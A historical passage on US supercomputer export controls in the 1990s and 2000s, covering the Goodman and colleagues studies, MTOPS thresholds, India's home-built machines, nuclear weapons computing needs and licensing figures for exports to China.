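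Goodman and colleagues thought the control had worked "beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, when there were few known cases of a hostile country secretly getting and using a Western supercomputer. Their claim for the 1990s was more modest: a restricted country could still get computing power, but later, at a higher price and without the manufacturer's help. They expected uncontrollable computers to reach 7,500 MTOPS by about 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. At that rate, a military use that needed 10,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 would have come within reach around 1998, so the control could have delayed it by about three years.

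India's experience supports the claim that export controls cause delay, but it also shows that they can encourage a new supplier. In 1986 the Indian weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Frustrated by the restrictions and the price, Indian institutes built their own machines, and by 1995 they had installed some in Canada, Germany and other countries. These computers still depended on Western chips and could not match American machines. In 1998 American officials believed that they reached only about 2,000 MTOPS.

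Delaying a country's access to computers did not always delay its weapons. The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that a country starting a nuclear programme could design a simple bomb on personal computers. China stood to gain most from faster computers, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had collected data from their own tests that May. The Stanford team had judged three years earlier that exports of such computers could not be controlled.

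In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer considered the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly hard to name a use that was vital to security, likely to interest a hostile country and possible only with a computer the government could control. In fiscal year 2004 American companies applied for licences to send China $35 million worth of computer equipment, software and technology, while their computer exports to China that year totalled $780 million. By then the controls cost exporters little, and they probably did little to limit what China could obtain.
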